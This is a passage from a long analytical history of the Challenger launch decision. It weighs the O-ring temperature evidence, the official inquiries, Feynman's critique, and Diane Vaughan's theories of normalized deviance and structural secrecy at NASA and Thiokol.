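In an ordinary readiness review, a contractor had to show that its hardware was fit to fly. Boisjoly testified that on January 27 the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. Lund, who had changed sides, told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol was used to defending its readiness to Marshall, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he had not noticed the change in the burden of proof until several days later.

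Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have met this standard. The two boosters had six field joints between them, and five of the six held during the launch. If the engineers had somehow proved that cold joints always fail, the launch would have shown they were wrong. They could only have argued that the cold made failure more likely.

The same thing happened with ice on the morning of the launch. NASA had left water trickling through the pad's pipes to keep them from freezing, and ice covered the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, could not predict where the ice would go at ignition, and its chief engineer thought launching was little better than "Russian roulette". But at the 9 a.m. meeting, Rockwell's representative said only that the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a reservation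 rather than an objection. A Rockwell vice president later said that contractors normally had to prove that a launch was safe, and that Rockwell had been unable to do so. The ice did not cause the accident, but the Commission concluded that NASA had appeared to want proof that launching was unsafe.

Not everyone on the call noticed a reversal. Robison and colleagues quote Brian Russell of Thiokol, who thought the discussion was much like any readiness review, and Hardy, who said that nobody in his right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. The two sides may have had different ideas of what needed justifying. To Mulloy, 24 flights and an approved set of launch rules had already established that the booster was ready, so Thiokol had to justify its new rule. To the engineers, the launch itself was new, because it would be more than 20 degrees colder than any previous flight.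 If so, people on both sides could sincerely believe they were applying the usual standard.

### The temperature record

The record of past flights might have settled the argument. Engineers could inspect the boosters from 23 flights before Challenger, and seven of those flights had damage in the field joints. The coldest of the seven, at 53°F, had three damaged rings, and the warmest, at 75°F, had two. The five in between had one each. Plotted against temperature, the seven points form a shallow U, which doesn't suggest that cold caused the damage. In *Challenger*, a teaching handout on this graph, Cherry remarks that if the 75°F flight had had one damaged ring instead of two, the U would have disappeared and people might have read the graph correctly.

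The U also depends on leaving out the other 16 flights. This table counts all 23.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

The middle column alone shows four damaged flights in the cold and three in the warmth, which is no clear pattern. With the right-hand column included, the damage rates are four out of four for cold flights and three out of 19 for warm ones. Nearly all the evidence about temperature is in the flights without damage, which can seem uninformative to someone studying damage.

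The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analyzed these 23 flights in a 1989 article. They used logistic regression to estimate how the probability *p* of damage changed with the joint temperature *t*. The model is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*, where a negative *b* means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. They fitted it separately to the number of damaged rings on each flight and to whether the flight had any damage. Both fits gave strong evidence that cold made damage more likely.

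A damaged ring had never destroyed a shuttle, so they also estimated the chance that damage would lead to a catastrophic failure of a field joint. They put it at 13 percent or more at 31°F, their figure for the launch temperature. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent. The 13 percent estimate is less certain because no shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F, so the fitted curve had to hold for another 22 degrees. Even the 2 percent estimate is alarming, since it implies losing a shuttle about once in every 50 launches in mild weather.

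### The argument over the charts

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts for the launch. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he wrote that the engineers had the right theory about cold, but none of their 13 charts plotted O-ring damage against temperature, and the charts omitted the temperatures of 22 of the 24 flights. Tufte drew the missing graph, which showed a score for O-ring damage rising steeply as the temperature fell. He claimed that if the engineers had shown it, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

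Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart. The engineers had O-ring temperatures for only two flights, 15 and 22. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for launch-day air temperatures and much other data, but he received none of it. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough, because rubber inside a steel joint warms and cools slowly, as flight 15 had shown. Calculating the rings' temperature required knowing how long each shuttle had stood on the pad and in what weather. Robison and colleagues say Tufte mixed air and O-ring temperatures on one axis.

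They also object to the other axis. Tufte's score combined erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers mainly feared blow-by. The engineers' two flights were consistent on that measure. Flight 22 had light gray soot along an arc of only 30 to 40 degrees, compared with the long black arcs on flight 15.

Boisjoly was defending himself in this paper, which is not always reliable. For example, it says that the engineers had argued in August 1985 against any further flights until someone fixed the joint, but Thiokol's briefing that month concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Still, the defense seems right on the main point. The engineers had an afternoon to prepare, and they did not have the numbers. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley were probably wrong to write that the graph of the seven damaged flights played an important role in the teleconference, since the people on the call had temperatures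 for only two of them.

The defense does not apply to the year before the launch. The Presidential Commission concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link between cold and O-ring damage, and Thiokol and Marshall could have done that analysis at any time after flight 15.

Even so, Tufte was probably too confident about what his graph would have achieved. In the fax Cherry quotes, Kilminster conceded that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat. He recommended launching anyway because the managers thought the joint could tolerate the extra damage. A graph showing more damage in the cold would have supported a point they had already partly conceded, but it would not have shown how much damage the joint could tolerate.

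### Failed communication or failed engineering

The Presidential Commission reported in June 1986 that the decision to launch was "flawed", chiefly because the people who made it did not know about the recent O-ring history, Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known. It relied on several inches of readiness paperwork, which never mention the O-rings, and on the officials' testimony. Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and Jesse Moore, who headed shuttle flights at headquarters, said that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and Thomas said that he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

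Aldrich also described how warnings had bypassed his office for months. Marshall had briefed headquarters on the seals in the summer of 1985 without involving him. Marshall and headquarters also handled the funding for the new steel cases directly between themselves, so he never saw a budget request that would have alerted him to the problem.

None of this suggests that senior officials knowingly gambled. Suspicion falls on the managers below them. The Commission was troubled by what it saw as Marshall's tendency to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. It also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer", which comes closest to a charge that someone traded safety for business. The order of events supports this finding, as does Boisjoly's sense of the pressure in the room. But Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had influenced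 him much, and he and Lund recalled an unemotional discussion of the facts. The Commission also wrote that neither Thiokol's managers nor Marshall's appeared to consider the O-ring risk critical during the readiness reviews. This suggests that if Thiokol's managers gave in to a customer, they did so because they underestimated the risk, not because they expected a disaster and hoped to be lucky.

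The House Committee on Science and Technology reached a different conclusion in October. Its report, *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), drew on ten hearings, the Commission's database and recordings of the launch teams. The committee agreed that Marshall should have passed on the engineers' concerns, but it saw the underlying problem as years of poor technical decisions by top people at NASA and Thiokol, rather than poor communication. It found that they had plenty of information about the joint but failed to understand what it meant.

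On this view, the Flight Readiness Review had "operated as well as its design permitted". Each review covered only what had fallen outside expected performance on the previous flight, and engineers had already declared erosion acceptable. Flight 24 launched only halfway through Challenger's reviews, so the earlier reviews had no new flight to examine. According to the House committee, Moore heard about the latest erosion only at the last review, where Mulloy described it as within the experience base. The Commission, however, found no technical issue in the records of that meeting. A review that checks hardware against a standard cannot detect that engineers set the standard wrongly.

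The committee also looked for evidence that middle managers had suppressed bad news, and it found none. Senior officials had delegated technical judgments, so the information they received was "filtered" in the sense that people with more expertise had already interpreted it. The committee noted that the engineers might have forced Aldrich to listen by formally proposing a new launch rule, which Mulloy had accused them of doing.

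The two inquiries disagree most sharply about what Moore and Aldrich would have done if they had known. The House committee saw no evidence that they would have decided differently. Two points support the committee's view: headquarters had kept flying after a detailed briefing on the seals in August, and the Commission was relying on what officials said about themselves after seven people had died. But the August briefing had recommended continuing to fly. Nobody at headquarters had ever had to respond to a contractor's advice not to launch, so the record cannot settle the question.

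The House Committee on Science and Technology made mixed findings on whether NASA and Thiokol had gambled deliberately. One finding, that they put schedules and cost ahead of flight safety, suggests that they had. The committee had good evidence of pressure, including a target of 24 flights a year, long strings of 11- and 12-hour shifts, and parts taken from one orbiter to repair another, and it accepted that Congress had helped create that pressure. It also found on the tapes that launch staff had waived a temperature rule for the external tank's nose cone by citing a backup method that did not work below 40°F. That was a real breach, though it had nothing to do with the O-rings. The committee concluded that managers had not understood or fully accepted the danger of the booster joint, so by its account they could not have knowingly gambled on it.

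### Feynman's two explanations

Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, starts with a disagreement over the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one shuttle. Past launches supported the engineers' estimate. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring the rate for a mature design slightly below 1 in 100. NASA set such figures aside because they came from unmanned rockets. It stated in one document that the probability of success for a vehicle with a crew was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

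Feynman thought NASA had come to treat successful flights as proof of safety, and he compared this to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives the first shot has learned little about the next. He objected in particular to managers claiming a "safety factor of three" because a ring had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail. A bridge built to carry three times its expected load has a safety factor of three. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its design called for no cracks. The joint's design likewise called for no erosion. The formula for predicting erosion was not reassuring either, since some of the measurements behind it were twice the predicted value.

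Feynman compared the shuttle flights to Russian roulette, but he did not claim to know whether NASA's managers understood the danger. He offered two explanations for their estimate of the risk. They might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or they might have sincerely believed their estimate, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. Only the first explanation involves deliberate deception, and he gave no direct evidence for it. His evidence was the size of the gap between the managers' and engineers' estimates, which either explanation would account for.

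He also checked whether standards had slipped elsewhere, and found that the rules for certifying turbine blades in the main engines had loosened step by step. Originally, a part could fly for half as long as two test samples had run without failing. When cracks appeared in the blades, NASA set the limit at the shortest running time at which it had found a crack, and some people then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke.

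Feynman found no sign that the people working on the shuttle's flight software were gradually fooling themselves, although they worked for the same agency and to the same launch schedule. A separate group tested every change the way a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious, even though it had harmed nobody.

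## Vaughan's account of how the risk came to seem normal, 1990 to 1997

Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began studying Challenger. She had written a book on corporate crime, and in December 1985 the organizers of a panel on secrecy in organizations asked her for a paper. Challenger broke apart a month later, and the hearings seemed to give her a perfect case, in which managers had broken safety rules to stay on schedule. According to *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), she expected a short project. It took about nine years, and her 1996 book argued that the managers had followed the rules and made a terrible mistake.

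### The case for a deliberate gamble

Vaughan started with an explanation that researchers who study business crime call *amoral calculation*. As she describes it in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), competition pressures managers to reach a goal. They compare what they would gain by breaking a law or rule with the penalty they expect, and they break it if the gain is greater.

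Some well-known cases of misconduct seem to have been calculated. Executives who fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment admitted they knew it was illegal. Ford officials compared the cost of correcting a dangerous flaw in the Pinto with the cost of the expected deaths, at $200,000 each, and kept making the car. But researchers have rarely been able to watch such decisions being made. Vaughan cites Grabosky's study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

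NASA seemed to fit this explanation too. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, and the program relied on fees from commercial satellite companies, so more flights meant more income. Engineers warned managers about the cold, and the managers launched anyway without telling their superiors about the warning, apparently in breach of NASA's rules. The explanation requires only that the managers knew the risk was serious and decided the schedule was worth it, not that they expected a disaster.

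Vaughan's own earlier theory also pointed to amoral calculation. In 1983 she had argued that scarcity pushes organizations toward breaking rules, that their structure gives people the opportunity, and that regulators fail to deter them. She took that explanation seriously enough to spend the first chapter of her 1996 book making the case for it.

### What the rules allowed

To test the idea, Vaughan picked the three most controversial rule violations that the Presidential Commission had alleged and checked them against NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, as she recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she found that all three actions had complied with the rules, so she threw out her hypothesis and started again.

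One of the three seems to have been Lawrence Mulloy's repeated waiving of the launch constraint on the boosters. Watching videos of the hearings, Vaughan saw that members of the Commission took "waive" to mean "ignore", although NASA's waivers were signed documents. She also looked into Richard Feynman's dismay at finding the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters. The same words appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle, for a reason given in a 1981 NASA document written before the first flight. Some risk would remain after engineers had done everything they could, and before each flight they had to decide whether it was acceptable. An insider would have taken the phrase to mean that somebody had done the required analysis.

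The launch constraint is a less clear example than Vaughan suggests. She concluded that a constraint called for an extra review and was not meant to stop flights, and Mulloy understood it the same way. But Marshall's 1980 letter was stricter, and the readiness briefings apparently never mentioned the constraint. The erosion itself was discussed openly, both at the review boards and at headquarters in August 1985.

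The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had also prepared the risk assessments for earlier flights and recommended flying. They could stop launches, and had once caused a two-month delay. NASA had postponed Challenger's launch three times and the previous launch seven times. Vaughan also found that all but one of the Thiokol engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. That makes it easier to believe that the managers did not expect a catastrophe either.

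Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, adds that NASA could have launched that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. A manager who thought the cold might destroy the shuttle could easily have reduced the risk by waiting until then. She also dismisses a rumor that NASA was hurrying so that President Reagan could talk to the crew during the State of the Union address, because NASA allowed crews no outside communication for their first 48 hours in orbit. While Thiokol's people talked privately, the top Marshall decision maker on the call was making a list of people to telephone to cancel the launch.

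This evidence can't show what a particular manager was thinking. Managers could have waited for the afternoon launch window, which suggests that they saw no great danger in launching that morning, but some may still have knowingly accepted a moderate risk. It is hard to believe that they knowingly took a grave one, because they would have been risking seven lives and the whole program to save a few hours.

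### Reading the events in order

Vaughan counted more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents at the National Archives to draw on, plus about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews that government investigators had conducted. Nearly 60 percent of the interviewees had never testified in public.

Vaughan began by sorting statements by topic, as she had done in earlier research, but gave up after a month. Sorting would have taken a year or more and separated each statement from what the speaker knew at that point. So she went through the decisions one at a time, starting in 1977, and compared what people said afterwards with what they had written at the time. She put off interviewing the five main NASA managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask them questions the Commission had not asked.

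The order matters because anyone who knows the outcome will pick out the warnings and the bad decisions. Vaughan thinks the Presidential Commission did this under time pressure. Its members searched the documents by keyword and name, which separated each memo from those before and after it. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. It also cited Leon Ray's 1977 memo as a judgment that the joint was unacceptable, although Ray had said only that leaving it unchanged was unacceptable. He later worked with a team that made some of the changes he had proposed.

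This method can also make a warning look weaker than it was. In his July 1985 memo, Roger Boisjoly wrote of a possible catastrophe. Vaughan argues that the word had little effect at NASA, where it was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts. When people were really worried, she says, they used euphemisms such as "a bad day". That may well explain why the memo alarmed so few of its readers. But Boisjoly also wrote that it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, which sounds like the sort of informal language she says people used for real worry.

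### The cycle

Reading in order, Vaughan saw the same sequence of decisions repeat. A booster came back with damage the design did not allow for, and the engineers treated it as a sign of possible danger. They found a cause and calculated how much damage the joint could withstand. If the damage was within that margin, they recommended accepting the risk, and the readiness reviews agreed. Once the shuttle had flown and returned safely, the decision became a precedent, so when worse damage appeared, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted.

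Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance. When the hardware did not perform as predicted, people first saw the evidence as a danger signal, then reinterpreted it in official decisions as acceptable and normal. Her definition concerns those decisions, so an engineer could sign one and still be worried, and by 1985 several did.

The deviance Vaughan found at NASA was in the hardware. People there used the safety protocols, and they came to accept the hardware damage by using them. Popular accounts often miss this. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for example, describes normalization of deviance as departures from safety protocols becoming ingrained. That description would fit a hospital where nurses have gradually stopped using a checklist, and Vaughan does think the same process can help explain rule-breaking elsewhere.

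Accepting the first damage was the most important step, because until then the standard had been no damage at all, and afterwards the only question was how much to accept. One manager told Vaughan that accepting the first anomaly was like losing your virginity: "You can't go back." Vaughan (2006) points out in *Changing NASA*, a chapter of NASA's volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, that the margin engineers calculated after the first damage showed the design could tolerate even more, so in effect they had approved some of the later damage before it happened.

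A very simple rule produces the same drift. It is only an illustration, and neither NASA nor Vaughan wrote it down:

*new limit = the larger of the old limit and the worst damage survived*

Suppose the erosion limit for the nozzle joint starts at zero, because the designers expected no erosion, and rises to match the damage whenever a flight exceeds it. Flights 10, 12 and 17 raise the limit to 39, 46 and then 171 thousandths of an inch. Flight 22 has erosion of 75 thousandths, nearly twice that of flight 10, but passes easily because it is less than half the new limit. The limit never goes down under this rule, and only the loss of a shuttle could show that it is too high.

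NASA's engineers did much more than this. They looked for causes, ran tests with damaged rings and changed their procedures, including after flight 17. Still, when Mulloy reported the erosion on flight 22 as within accepted experience, his reasoning was much like the rule.

Vaughan thinks the small steps were essential. If all the damage had appeared at once, or in a visible pattern, it might have shaken the group's belief that the joint was safe. The link with cold might have been such a pattern if anyone had looked for it.

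### Mixed, weak and routine signals

The shuttle also came back from every flight with something wrong. It was a new design, no laboratory could reproduce all the forces of a flight, and NASA meant to repair and reuse it, so a problem with the boosters did not in itself alarm the engineers. Vaughan sorts the warnings they received into three kinds, according to how each looked to them at the time.

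A *mixed* signal is a sign of danger followed by signs that all is well. For example, a booster comes back with a damaged O-ring, and the engineers trace the damage to a specific cause, which could be as small as a piece of lint on the ring. They fix the problem, the next few flights come back without ring damage, and everyone reasonably concludes that the fix worked.

*Weak* signals are hard to interpret or seem to have a cause that is unlikely to recur. Vaughan's example is the damage after the freeze of January 1985, because nobody expected another freeze like it. In Boisjoly's words, there was "no scramble to get temperature data".

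A signal becomes *routine* when it occurs so often that people find it reassuring. By mid-1985, according to Vaughan, O-rings were eroding on every flight, and the engineers took this as evidence that they understood the joint.

Vaughan slightly oversimplifies the routine signals. She writes that the erosion occurred exactly as the engineers had predicted, but the damage on flights 17 and 22 exceeded their predictions.

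Calling the warnings mixed, weak or routine also risks circularity, because almost any missed warning can be described that way afterwards. These labels explain more if NASA did respond to strong signals, and apparently it did. Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flying to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine.

Vaughan finds all three kinds of signal in the charts Thiokol presented on the eve of the launch. The signal was mixed because some of the data undercut the proposed 53°F limit. Marshall's managers had already seen some of the charts in presentations that supported launching, so those charts were a routine signal. The case for 53°F rested on engineers' observations rather than a calculation, which made it a weak signal by NASA's standards.

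### What 24 safe flights could prove

Every safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was tolerable. By January 1986, shuttles had returned safely 24 times.

Suppose that every flight has the same probability *p* of disaster and that the flights are independent. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. To find the highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

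*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So at 95 percent confidence, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate of up to nearly 12 percent per flight, though the true rate may have been far lower. The table shows how likely the same record would be at several failure rates, including the estimates Feynman discussed.

| Chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
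|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (NASA managers) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (working engineers) | 79% |
| 1 in 25 (past solid rockets) | 38% |
| Nearly 12 in 100 | 5% |

The managers' estimate of the risk was a thousand times lower than the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, yet 24 safe flights would have been unsurprising under either. They were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence, NASA would have needed 299 safe flights in a row, which would have taken more than 12 years at its target of 24 flights a year.

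Even this calculation makes the record look better than it was, because the flights differed and none had been as cold as Challenger's would be. The damaged rings provided much more information than the number of safe returns, but a group that was already confident could treat the damage as part of the success.

### The culture of production

The engineers knew that the joint was working but not why it behaved as it did, and the cycle alone does not explain why they didn't ask to stop flying until they found out. Vaughan attributes this to what she calls the *culture of production*, the shared assumptions about cost, schedule, hierarchy and rules that made continuing to fly look normal. She traces this culture to political bargains made long before anyone saw a burned O-ring.

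During the Apollo moon program, Congress gave NASA more or less what it asked for, and the agency developed a culture of rigorous, quantitative engineering. Then the Vietnam War strained the federal budget and support for space exploration faded. NASA won approval for the shuttle by promising that it would fly often and largely pay for itself by carrying satellites. From then on, the agency's funding depended on its launch schedule. After the fourth flight, NASA and President Reagan declared the shuttle "operational", officially ending the test period. NASA was also handing more work to contractors, and the government was demanding more accountability from its agencies. Both changes brought more rules and paperwork, and managers and engineers worked evenings and weekends to keep up. Vaughan's 1997 article *The Trickle-Down Effect* is named for the way such policy decisions affect the people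 doing risky work.

In Apollo's technical culture, engineers had to support their arguments with numbers, and the numbers indicated that the joint was an acceptable risk. Finding out why the rings were eroding would have meant a long halt for tests. Under the schedule, flights could be halted only for a proven danger, and nobody could prove the danger without the tests. The chief engineer of the booster project told Vaughan in 1992 that a redesign would take money and time, so somebody first had to show that the existing part was unsafe to fly, and nobody had. The sheer number of procedures also reassured people, because those who had followed every rule felt that they had done all they could for safety.

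Cost also influenced which problems got attention. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time each day on parachutes than on O-rings. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank, and NASA lost expensive hardware it had planned to reuse. He said eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences."

Vaughan stresses that engineers shared these assumptions. Most of NASA's managers had trained as engineers, and engineers learn to expect tight budgets and to settle for a design that is good enough. On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline. They wanted a decision before crews started fueling the shuttle soon after midnight, because draining the tank again was slow and expensive. To meet the deadline, they divided up the charts and faxed them without going over them together, which is partly why the charts contained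 the inconsistencies that Marshall's managers attacked.

Vaughan concluded that the launch resulted from conformity. Marshall's managers challenged the data harshly, as they were supposed to, and the engineers accepted that they needed numbers to make their case. Everyone followed the usual rules about who could speak and who decided. Vaughan used her remaining concept, structural secrecy, to explain why people outside the group did not step in.

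### Rules, power and responsibility

Sociologists and participants have challenged this account on several grounds. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds it mostly persuasive but objects that Vaughan infers too much from managers' compliance with the rules, since someone can follow every procedure and still act in bad faith. Meiksins also thinks Vaughan had relatively little access to events inside Thiokol, where concern about the rings may have been greater than it appeared. This seems fair, and her account of events inside Thiokol is the weakest part of her case. The written record of the years before the launch is long and detailed, but the half-hour caucus in which Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation is known mainly from the recollections of people who had reason to defend themselves.

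Charles Perrow, the sociologist known for arguing that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems, thought Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation. In his view, managers under pressure to launch used their authority over the engineers. Some of what happened the night before the launch supports him. Managers at Marshall, Thiokol's customer, reacted angrily to the advice not to launch, and four Thiokol managers then overruled their engineers. Meiksins adds that Thiokol seems to have raised its concerns only after NASA asked, which suggests that its dependence on NASA affected what it was willing to say.

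Vaughan replies that she gives production pressure a larger role than her critics do. She argues that for years it had affected what both managers and engineers considered reasonable, rather than just tempting a few managers at the end, as in the usual story. She also thinks that blaming Marshall's managers protects more powerful people, including the members of Congress, White House officials and NASA leaders who had promised cheap, routine flights without paying for them.

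Culture explains the years from 1977 to 1985 better than power does, because the engineers themselves kept recommending that the shuttle fly. Power explains the caucus rather well. Vaughan acknowledges that Marshall's managers intimidated the engineers, and we do not need a theory of shared culture to see why Robert Lund changed his vote after his boss told him to think like a manager. Culture may still help explain why the managers found the case for launching convincing.

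Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed at NASA and Thiokol, and she reports that only Boisjoly disputed her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. The others' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because her account cleared most of them of wrongdoing. Allan McDonald, who had argued against the launch from Kennedy, also held managers responsible. He and Mulloy disagreed about what the motor's 40°F limit covered. Their dispute shows that the claim that everyone followed the rules is incomplete, because a manager who has to choose between two readings of a rule can be blamed for choosing badly.

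Robert Allinson, who writes about management ethics, makes the point about blame much more forcefully in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998). He accepts that managers may have had no formal duty to report the teleconference to their superiors, but argues that an urgent danger to human life can require people to break a rule. In his view, whoever wanted to put seven people at risk had to justify doing so, and "mistake" is far too mild a word. He also complains that nobody had told the astronauts about the O-rings.

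Allinson overstates his case when he says the engineers unanimously opposed launching, since Vaughan found that some of those on the call favored it. He also argues that an organization that put safety first would not have launched, but this does not address Vaughan's claim that the managers believed the launch was safe enough. His point about the astronauts is harder to answer, because managers who sincerely thought the risk acceptable could still have told the crew about it and let them judge for themselves.

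In the 1998 article, Vaughan writes that punishment is appropriate when people's actions cause social harm. She objects to stopping there, because an organization that replaces its managers but keeps the same budget, schedule and structure will put the new managers under the same pressures.

Vaughan is less consistent about whether anyone could have acted differently. Allinson quotes a passage from her 1996 book in which she says it is "unlikely that the decision they reached could have been otherwise", given the cultures to which the participants belonged. That does make them sound as if they had no choice. But a year later, in her article for firefighters, she wrote that demanding hard numbers makes sense when engineers want to launch, but that their concern and hunches should be enough when they want to stop a launch. She thought the result might have been different if everyone had tried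 to make sense of the data together. Marshall's managers could have run the teleconference that way, and George Hardy had already said that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

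## Vaughan's account of how the organization hid the danger from itself

By 1985 the people who worked on the boosters had grown used to damaged O-rings. Several groups had the job of questioning them: the higher boards in NASA's Flight Readiness Review, safety offices at headquarters and the centers, and an outside panel that Congress had set up. None of them stopped the flights. Diane Vaughan attributes this to structural secrecy, the subject of a chapter in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She defines it in her 1998 article as the way an organization's structure, and its relations with its regulators, make it harder to know and understand what people do at work.

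In any large organization, people in one unit can't see much of what people in another are doing. They may work in different cities and use different technical terms, and they rarely have time to keep up with each other's hardware. Rules meant to spread information can backfire by producing paperwork that nobody reads. Executive summaries leave things out by design. Vaughan argues that these ordinary conditions, rather than anyone's scheming, hid how serious the O-ring problem was.

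### Neither a cover-up nor a lost message

Vaughan says that investigators wrongly accused NASA's managers of individual secrecy, or breaking rules to hide the booster problems. Her claim that no rule violations occurred is too strong. Project offices had to tell Level II about any launch constraint, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Marshall had not done so after flight 17. Managers also filtered some information deliberately. Stanley Reinartz chose not to tell Arnold Aldrich about Thiokol's worries on the eve of the launch, and Roger Boisjoly says that NASA managers had a warning about cold toned down. But managers who wanted to hide the erosion would hardly have put it on charts for successive review boards. Structural secrecy can explain why those boards were not alarmed, even if a few people also withheld information.

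In her 2006 chapter for NASA, Vaughan writes that structure affected both the flow of information and how people interpreted it. She goes further in her 2004 article, saying that everyone knew about the recurring damage and that the question was how they defined the risk. Structural secrecy is also easy to confuse with a failure to pass on information, and the introduction to *NASA Cultures*, the part of the book that contains her chapter, equates it with a lack of communication between layers of the agency.

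A manager in Washington who reads on a chart that an O-ring has eroded "within experience base" learns about the erosion and also learns to regard it as normal, because the people who reported it already do. Nothing else on the chart would lead the manager to see it differently.

"Everyone" is an exaggeration, since Aldrich testified that warnings about the seals had bypassed his office for months. Some information about the O-rings never arrived, and some arrived in a form that made it look harmless.

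### From the joint to headquarters

Because of specialization, each group saw only part of the problem. Besides the stronger leak check and the new putty, the Presidential Commission listed several changes at Kennedy that might have contributed to the increase in O-ring damage. Workers stopped inspecting the O-rings on site and laid the putty in a different pattern. NASA also reused more motor cases, and a new contractor took over assembly. People knew about each of these changes, but no one compared them with the record of damage.

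Marshall's reliability and quality assurance office should have assembled the data properly. Its director, Wiley Bunn, told the Commission that his people had the data but never did this. If they had, he said, "the data just jumps off the page at you." Vaughan notes that after the accident, two of the Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, charted temperature against damage for all the launches and found a correlation. Finding it evidently did not require a seal specialist, though the investigators had the advantage of knowing which part had failed.

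A narrow specialty could also keep people quiet. According to Vaughan, some participants in the prelaunch teleconference had useful information but did not mention it, because they had not worked on the boosters recently or thought others knew more. The one Thiokol engineer who feared a catastrophe said nothing during the call, in keeping with NASA's norms about who could speak.

Doubts also disappeared as briefings got shorter at higher levels of review. According to Vaughan, arguments that lasted a day at the lowest level took up ten minutes at the top review, which no longer included the contradictory data or the ambiguity.

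Jesse Moore, who headed shuttle flights at headquarters, got a briefing of this kind in July 1985, after flight 17 came back with damage to both rings in a nozzle joint. He heard that the rings had eroded and that the project had raised the leak-check pressure to 200 pounds per square inch in response. He understood that this would reduce or eliminate the erosion, and the project closed the item. Apparently nobody told him that the stronger check could blow holes in the putty, or that technicians had been using it since about the time field-joint damage became common. They had already used it on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded. Nor did anyone remind him that the field joint, unlike the nozzle joint, no longer had an official backup. The Commission concluded that Moore "was not being intentionally deceived" but "was obviously misled".

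Moore could have asked about any of this, but only if he had known there was something to ask about. The briefing presented the higher pressure as the solution, so he had little reason to suspect that it was contributing to the problem.

Signatures also hid doubt. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) observed that a consensus-based review process, with signatures from everyone responsible, in effect made nobody accountable. It also found that managers knew less about anomalies at each stage of review, partly because each level had to produce an agreed decision. A signature looks the same whether the signer is almost certain or has only just been persuaded. William Lucas, Marshall's director, could not tell from the signed fax he saw on the morning of the launch that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

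The Critical Items List should have made the joint stand out, but more than 700 parts had the same rating. In her 2006 chapter, Vaughan cites the Commission's finding that the number of entries made each seem less serious. The shuttle had 60 million parts according to one of her articles and 60,000 according to another. Even at the lower figure, no board could have looked closely at more than a tiny fraction of them.

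The joint's criticality label was also often wrong. Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the field joint as Criticality 1-R on March 7, 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. Bunn called this "a sheer quality escape", NASA's term for an avoidable problem that quality staff missed.

The best example of structural secrecy may be a little-noticed change to the reporting rules. Until March 1983, Level III had to tell Level II about every problem with flight-critical hardware, including trends and how it resolved each problem. NASA then limited the requirement to problems with hardware that several projects shared or with the interfaces between projects' hardware. Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at Johnson, proposed the change. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system because the old requirements were not productive now that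 the shuttle was operational.

As a result, Level II, the office responsible for the shuttle as a whole, no longer received regular reports of safety problems in the boosters. Marshall issued a list of open problems every month in 1984 and 1985, but none went to Level II's management. One copy went to Johnson, addressed to an engineer in the flight control division. A contractor there received statistics on the status of the problems, but no descriptions of them. Nobody seems to have intended to hide the O-ring problems. Raines, a safety official, was trying to reduce paperwork, and managers had too much to read.

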